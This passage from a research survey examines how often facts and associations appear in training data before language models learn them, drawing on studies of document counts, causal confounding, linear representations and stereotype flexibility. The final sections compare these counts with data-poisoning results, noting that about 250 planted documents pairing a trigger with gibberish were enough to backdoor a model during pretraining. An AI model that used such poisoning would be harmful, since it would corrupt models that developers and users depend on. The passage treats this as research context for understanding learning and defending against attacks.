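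Measurements inside the model may give an earlier warning. Attention patterns improve before accuracy does, and Hedderich predicted memorisation better from the effects of individual training texts than from loss, especially early in training and in larger models. So far, researchers have used these methods only on tasks or texts they had already chosen to study. The methods could help a developer track a suspected association, but finding an unsuspected one is much harder.

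## Evidence from the training data of existing models

Most of a language model's associations come from text that nobody planted. If the training data is public, researchers can count how often a subject and an attribute appear together, then test whether the trained model links them. Associations that a model knows reliably often appear thousands of times in the data, although some backdoors need only a few hundred planted examples or fewer.

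### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used this method on trivia questions, such as which city the poet Dante was born in. They counted a document as relevant to that question if it mentioned both Dante and Florence, the answer. To recognise different forms of a name, they used an entity linker, a program that matches words in a text to entries in a database.

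BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that if only its size changed, BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

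Later studies support the general pattern. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. Model size and the frequency of the topic together explained 60% of the variation in recall among 16 models from four families. In *NanoKnow* (2026), nanochat, a small open model, was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 training documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five.

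Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, counted sentences instead of documents. They trained eight models with 172 million to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia, then had them choose among possible answers. The models chose correctly for 26% to 33% of the facts that appeared in fewer than 1,024 sentences, and for 79% to 89% of the more frequent ones. Christoph and colleagues modelled the chance of a correct answer after x sentences as

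P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

A higher α means that a model learns more from each sentence. α ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. By the formula, the least efficient model needs about 840 sentences to reach 50% accuracy, and the most efficient needs about 110. The formula is less reliable at higher accuracies. It predicts that the most efficient model would reach only 78% after 100,000 sentences, but that model scored 85% across all facts with at least 1,024 sentences.

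The counts are also imprecise. Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained some relevant information. Searching for exact names can be worse. A text about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", which is also a city, or just "the team". *LMEnt* reports that, in its tests, as few as 27% of the passages found by such searches were about the right subject.

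### Why a correlation with frequency can mislead

Frequency is not assigned at random. Facts that appear often tend to concern famous subjects, and models may find these easier for other reasons. Suppose a model answers the following shares of questions correctly:

| | Many relevant documents | Few relevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| Famous subjects | 80% | 70% |
| Obscure subjects | 40% | 30% |

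If 90% of the facts with many documents concern famous subjects, and 90% of the facts with few documents concern obscure ones, overall accuracy is 76% for the first group and 34% for the second. This 42-point gap makes frequency look very important, but the gap is only 10 points among equally famous subjects.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, corrected for such differences with a standard formula from causal inference:

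P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

X is the property of the training data, Y is the model's answer, and Z is the confounder (fame in the example). do(X) means setting X deliberately instead of observing it. The formula averages the results within each level of fame and would recover the gap of 10 points. It works only if researchers have identified and measured the important confounders.

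Comparing models trained on different datasets is of limited help because the same questions tend to have many or few relevant documents in each dataset. Kandpal and colleagues ranked questions by their number of relevant documents in five datasets, and the correlations between the rankings were 0.87 to 0.97. They did rule out the alternative explanation that questions about rare facts are simply harder, because people who could read the background text were most accurate on those questions.

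Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters after deleting the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that had originally had many such documents, which suggests that the documents had contributed to the model's accuracy. But the deletions removed about 30% of the training data and made the model slightly worse overall, so part of the drop may have been unrelated to the deleted facts.

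Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, found facts that OLMo 2 models had learned between two checkpoints, replaced some of the documents from that stretch of training, and repeated that training. When they replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, which was at most 4.7% of the documents, accuracy on those facts fell but remained 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. The models failed to learn the facts only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either one, which was 17% to 44% of the text.

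Shared mentions therefore help a model learn a fact, but the model also uses other evidence. Some of it could come from documents that connect the two names indirectly, and some from earlier training, which the researchers left unchanged.

Counting names alone is less informative. *MemoReason* (2026) compared a model's answers about 100 documents before and after replacing the real names with invented ones. The drop in accuracy was not clearly larger for documents with more common names (r = −0.10; the confidence interval included zero). The test averaged the counts of separate names, so it provides little information about how often the names appeared together.

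### How often a relation appears before it becomes linear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied when models develop a simple internal rule for a relation, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. They looked for a matrix W and a list of numbers b such that

o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the model's representation of the musician and o is its representation of the instrument as it produces the answer. If the same W and b work for most musicians, the relation is linear. This is more demanding than the linear readability that predicted generalisation in the animal experiment, which only requires a straight boundary between groups.

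Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples per relation. They then used them to edit the representation of, say, Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The share of edits that work is called causality. It averaged above 90% once the subjects and answers in a relation had appeared together often enough:

| Model | Parameters | Average shared appearances per pair |
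|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

For the OLMo models, the researchers counted how often the subject and answer appeared, separately and together, in the exact sequences that the model had processed by each of eight checkpoints. Relations above the threshold were usually linear even at the earliest checkpoint, after 41 billion of the roughly 2 trillion training tokens. Causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer appeared together (0.82) than with the count for the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59) alone.

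These figures are averages over all the pairs in a relation, so they don't show how many examples a single fact needs. A model can also answer correctly without a linear rule. When its prompt included five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality for that relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues note that they cannot draw causal conclusions because they did not retrain the models on altered data. The correlation was also weaker, at 0.42, for commonsense relations, such as the one between a fruit and its colour.

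The same measurements can give a rough estimate of what is in a model's undisclosed training data. A formula fitted to OLMo-7B estimated how often an answer appeared in GPT-J's training data, and 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten. How often the subject and answer appeared together matters more for associations, but in most tests the formula estimated this little better than guessing the average.

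### How the text expresses an association

A count treats every mention alike, but "airplanes are fast" and "airplanes with new engines are fast" may teach a model different things. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested how such differences affect associations between a category and a feature. For each prompt, they calculated

G = log P(feature | prompt) − log P(most probable next word | prompt)

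G is zero when the feature is the model's most probable next word and negative otherwise. For the feature "fast", G should be highest for the top prompt in this table and lowest for the bottom one, although an irrelevant detail should make little difference.

| Context | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Strengthening | Airplanes with strong engines are |
| None | Airplanes are |
| Irrelevant | Red airplanes are |
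| Weakening | Airplanes with broken engines are |
| Contradictory | Slow airplanes are |

Mun and colleagues compared each prompt with the next one down for 199 associations, including 50 stereotypes about nationality or gender. Random guessing would put half of these pairs in the right order. The researchers tested ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and two OLMo 3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion.

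Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details. The smallest Pythia model passed this comparison for 71% of associations, and the models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters passed for 96%. But a strengthening context raised G for 82% of associations in the smallest model and for only about 50% in the largest. Mun and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise the plain statement more strongly and so respond less to context.

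All the models were close to chance at telling weakening contexts from irrelevant ones. They ranked weakening contexts above contradictory ones for only 10% to 24% of associations, far worse than chance. This may be because opposites often appear together in text, so "slow" may make "fast" more probable even when the sentence makes no sense.

### Which kinds of text help

The researchers then used a language model to sort excerpts from the training data by how they expressed each association. They also calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a category c and a feature f share a document than they would by chance:

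PMI = log [P(c, f) / (P(c) × P(f))]

The next table shows how each property of the data correlated with the share of comparisons that a model got right.

| Property of the training data | Pythia | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | −0.05 to 0.01 up to 410 million parameters, 0.07 to 0.14 from 1 billion | −0.08 (7 billion), 0.09 (32 billion) |
| Share of strengthening contexts | highest at 410 million (0.21) and 12 billion (0.20) | 0.16 (32 billion) |
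| Share of plain statements | −0.14 to −0.04 | −0.13 (7 billion), −0.11 (32 billion) |
| Share of unexplained exceptions | −0.18 to −0.04 | −0.02 (7 billion), −0.05 (32 billion) |

PMI seems to help only larger models, while strengthening contexts seem to help at several sizes. The correlations are weak, and even a correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Only two were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests: PMI for the largest Pythia model and strengthening contexts for the largest OLMo 3 model. The apparent harm from plain statements was not significant for any model.

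Individual cases fit the pattern better. "Blueberries are rich in antioxidants" was among the associations the models handled least flexibly, despite its very high PMI. Plain statements made up 67% of the excerpts about it, compared with a median of about 1%.

### Testing the effect of repetition

Mun and colleagues tested the effect of repetition directly by training models with 68 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. They added stories about two invented categories, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. They included one of these stories for every 100 samples, or about 21,000 in a set of 2.1 million. They trained different models on plain statements, individual examples, exceptions, informative contexts or a mixture.

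The model trained on the mixture got 51% of the comparisons right, compared with 49% for contexts alone and 47% for plain statements alone. Scores varied much more between kinds of comparison. After training on plain statements, the model ignored irrelevant details 90% of the time, but strengthening contexts raised G only 3% of the time. After training on contexts, it ignored irrelevant details 35% of the time, and strengthening contexts raised G 62% of the time.

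Repetition may therefore hurt because a model memorises the sentence without learning when the feature applies. But the measure probably exaggerates the effect. G cannot rise above zero, so if "poor" is already the most probable word after "The valins are", no context can raise it further. The model trained on plain statements did complete that prompt with "poor". The mixture's small advantage could also come from that model reading a larger set of stories once, while the models trained on a single kind read theirs four times.

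Training on exceptions alone produced the worst results, about 10 points below the mixture. That model was trained on examples of valins who were not poor, but not on the claim that valins are usually poor. The experiment therefore does not show whether exceptions can weaken a stereotype a model has already learned.

The stereotype that Japanese people are hardworking was one of the three least flexible real associations in both model families. Low flexibility means that the models did not adjust the stereotype properly to context, not that they lacked it. Nadkarni and colleagues provide stronger evidence that training text affects stereotypes. They swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions and repeated part of the training. The retrained models relied less on gender stereotypes when identifying which person a pronoun referred to.

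### Why these counts are larger

The 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in pretraining all paired the same phrase with the same response. By contrast, if only a third of Kandpal and colleagues' relevant documents contain the answer, only about 3,300 out of 10,000 are useful. The backdoor test also required only one reaction, producing gibberish after a trigger, whereas Merullo and colleagues looked for a single rule that works across a whole relation.

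The study averages over very different facts, so its counts don't show how many documents any one fact needed. BLOOM correctly answered a quarter of the questions that had about 10 relevant documents, but it still failed on many that had 10,000.

Ordinary text also contains competing evidence. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but Elazar and colleagues found that the place mentioned most often alongside him in their data was Chicago. The 32 models they studied tended to choose answers that often appeared with the subject, even when the question asked about a different relation. Pages about Obama's career in Chicago can therefore compete with pages that give his birthplace. A rare trigger phrase has few or no competing associations.

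Finally, researchers who count documents in a finished dataset cannot control when the model reads them. If a model learns a fact after 50 documents and then reads another 4,950 that mention it, a count over the whole dataset gives 5,000. The opposite can also happen if the model forgets early documents before it reads the next ones. Merullo and colleagues reduced this problem by counting up to each checkpoint, but their first checkpoint came after 41 billion tokens. A relation that became linear before then could have needed far fewer examples than they recorded.
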